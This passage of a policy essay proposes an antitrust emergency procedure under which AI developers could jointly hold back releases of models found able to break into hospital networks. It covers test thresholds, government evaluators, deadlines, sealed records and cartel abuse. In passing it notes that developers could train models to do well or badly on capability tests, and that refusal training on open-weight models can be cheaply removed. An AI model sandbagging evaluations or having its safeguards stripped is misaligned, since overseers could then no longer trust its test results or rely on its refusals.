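David Lawrence, a former Antitrust Division official, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Suppose that without a hold there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack so serious that the government withdraws all three models, and that a 14-day hold would prevent it. The hold increases the developers' expected output only if the withdrawal would have lasted more than 140 days. By comparison, the US government's export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026 lasted 18 days. If the 60-day training hold delayed sales by 60 days, the threshold would be 600 days. The argument is much stronger if a court also counts the output that hospitals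 would lose, but it might consider only the market for AI models.

John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had weakened their position by talking about slowing down. He thought they could instead have asked to write safety protocols together, which would have delayed releases.

Alder should follow that advice and make a separate request for each part of its plan. The release hold supports work on a specific safeguard, while the training hold is based on a guess about stronger models. The Australian regulator would probably allow the testing and the release hold, with a competition lawyer present at the meetings, and consult the public before deciding on the training hold. It also considered the health insurers' request in parts in 2021. The US Justice Department would probably clear the sharing and the testing, but would probably clear either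 hold only if a federal agency directed it.

### What would start an emergency procedure for AI

A procedure designed for this case could combine the speed of Australian interim authorisation with the technical knowledge of an American sponsoring agency. In the United States it would need a statute, because an agency's letter cannot stop private suits. Passing one would take time, and Just Security notes that Congress passed its cybersecurity exemption 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies could meanwhile promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That promise would help with Alder's warnings and tests but not with its holds.

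The law would first need a way to decide what counts as an emergency. The Banks–Schiff bill has a usable list of dangers, and Alder's discovery fits the part about AI that could "substantially facilitate" the development or use of an offensive cyber weapon. With a list, companies can know in advance whether they qualify. But almost any model that is good at programming could help someone write attack software, so developers might be able to claim an emergency at any time. A list can also omit the next danger, and that is a good argument for leaving the term undefined, as Australia did.

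A measured threshold would be narrower. The law could set it, for example, at a model breaking into a certain share of test networks without help. Choosing the number is difficult, and Noqta reports that the threshold was one of two sticking points in negotiations over the US government's voluntary testing scheme. That scheme uses classified benchmarks. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are sensible.

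The best compromise is probably the bill's list, with a published threshold wherever testers can agree on one. The law should also require evidence that at least two of the participants' models are dangerous, because if only Alder's model is, Alder can fix it without an agreement.

### Who would confirm the danger

Government testers could confirm the danger without relying on the developers for money or access. According to Noqta, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency expect to play central roles in the voluntary scheme. But both answer to the President, and President Trump has dismissed the executives' calls for a slowdown. A different president might be too ready to find an emergency.

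The independent evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company could also make the formal finding. Holland & Knight gives the research organisation METR as an example. Evaluators who already knew the systems could answer faster, but they would depend on the companies' goodwill to do their work. It seems better for government testers to make the finding and use the evaluators' records as evidence.

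The testers should decide only whether the models have the capability. Whether a joint pause is a good response depends partly on customers and competitors, so that decision belongs to the competition authority.

With only three days to make such a finding, the testers will sometimes be wrong. The Banks–Schiff bill avoids the delay by requiring no confirmation, but then a judge may have to decide years later whether the danger was real. A rough finding made while the models are available to test is better evidence than the judge's later conclusion.

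### Deadlines and silence

The competition authority could have two days after the technical finding to decide on a release hold, and until day 14 to decide on a training hold. A deadline may lead an official to refuse a good plan to be safe, or to approve a bad one without reading it properly. But without a deadline, a release hold could end before the authority decided whether to allow it.

The law also has to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Under automatic approval, a staff shortage cannot block an urgent plan, but companies have a reason to file late on the Friday before a holiday. Automatic refusal means that an official has to take responsibility for every restriction on competition, but it also lets the authority block a plan by ignoring it.

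American law on research joint ventures avoids this choice. Under the U.S. Code (2011), courts cannot review what the Attorney General or the FTC does, or fails to do, about a notification. Neither side in an antitrust case can use the agency's action as evidence for or against a claim. This suits a venture that does not need the agency's approval, but Alder needs it.

Whether companies may proceed when the authority doesn't respond should depend on what they want to do. They should be allowed to hold a release for 14 days once the testers have confirmed the danger, because an unnecessary hold delays the release by two weeks, while a developer may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous release. They should need explicit approval for a 60-day training hold, because the danger is less immediate and an unnecessary delay would do more harm. Each developer could still postpone its own training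 while waiting for approval.

### Sealed records

The technical findings should stay sealed, but the authority should announce within two days that a pause exists, who has joined it and when it ends. The announcement would warn hospitals to update their software, and smaller developers cannot object to an agreement they have not heard of. A reasonable argument for keeping even this secret is that an announcement could prompt attackers to look for the same weakness. An authority that feared an immediate attack could delay the announcement by a few days if it gave its reasons in writing.

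Congressional committees could see the sealed file within 14 days, as they can for the oil companies' transcripts. This would let people who did not approve the pause read the file, but it would not replace public scrutiny, since committee members could not discuss what they had read.

The U.S. Senate bill would also allow the Justice Department to use a company's notice only to seek an injunction. This would encourage companies to be frank. But if a notice revealed a price-fixing agreement, the Department could not use the notice to prosecute the companies involved, so the law should make an exception for conduct unrelated to safety.

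### Expiry and review

Both holds should end automatically, on day 14 and day 60. After the agreement expired, each developer could still hold back its own model. But if Birch will not wait unless Alder does too, the original problem returns, and a dangerous model could reach the market before the safeguard is ready. One 14-day extension, after new tests, would give the engineers more time. Unlimited extensions could make the procedure the ordinary way for rivals to set their release dates.

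Participants should also be free to leave. A penalty for leaving would make the pause more reliable, but it would force a company that no longer believed in the danger to keep its product off the market or pay its rivals. The payments between the Hawaiian airlines discouraged competition in much the same way. An independent tester could instead monitor each participant and tell the others if one resumed.

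An authority that had no part in the approval should publish a full review within 90 days of the end of the pause. The review should cover whether the danger was real, what the companies learned about one another and whether they used it commercially. A danger that the companies removed can look exaggerated afterwards, so the authority should judge them on what they knew at the time. They should lose protection for past conduct only if they gave false information or hid something important. The review would come too late to help customers who had waited for the models, but it would give developers a reason not to invent an emergency.

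### Could large developers use emergencies to hold back rivals?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the exemption request a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. Companies could abuse the procedure in this way.

Suppose Alder has the best model on the market and learns that Birch will release a better one next week. Alder announces an alarming test result and proposes a two-week joint hold on releases. Birch can refuse and look reckless, or agree and lose two weeks of its advantage. Four such holds in a year would stop releases for 56 days.

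Requiring the testers to examine Birch's model as well as Alder's would prevent the crudest version of this. It would not help if the danger was real but Alder had known about it since March and reported it only in June, when Birch was about to launch. Participants should have to hand over dated test records so that reviewers can later check when each of them first knew. A company could also be required to get a full authorisation before using the procedure a second time in the same year, though this would be a problem if it made two serious discoveries.

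Smaller developers should receive the safeguard as soon as it works, at no charge. The pause should bind only the companies that agree to it, because otherwise the largest developers could stop everyone else from selling. The drawback is that a fourth developer could release an equally dangerous model on day 5. If the danger is serious enough to stop every developer, the government should issue the order itself and take responsibility for it. Felstead thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

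Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring developers to release capable versions of their models on a regular schedule in exchange for an antitrust exemption. The weights would be public, so anyone could run and adapt the models, but independent testers would check the risks before each release. This would help smaller companies compete and might make an exemption easier to accept. But it is a poor condition for an emergency approval, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Just Security notes that users can cheaply remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. Congress could attach the condition to a permanent exemption and leave it out of a two-week hold.

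### Alder's case under the proposed procedure

1. **Day 0.** Alder holds back its own model, sends Birch and Cedar a technical warning and notifies the government testers.
2. **Day 1.** Birch and Cedar each decide whether to hold back their own models. All three give the testers access and hand over their dated records.
3. **Day 3.** The testers report whether at least two of the models can break into hospital networks. If not, the procedure ends.
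4. **Day 5.** The competition authority allows or refuses the release hold. If it does not answer, the hold can begin.
5. **Day 7.** The authority announces the pause and its end date. The technical findings stay sealed.
6. **Day 14.** The release hold ends unless new tests justify the single extension. The authority must also have decided on the training hold, which cannot begin without its approval.
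7. **Day 60.** Any training hold ends.
8. **Day 150.** The reviewing authority has published its report by now.

The developers would have legal protection for the last nine days of the 14-day release hold, one day fewer than under Australian interim authorisation. For the first five days, each developer would have to hold back its own model without any promise from the others. A US statute could also bar private claims under American antitrust law, which Australian authorisation could not do.
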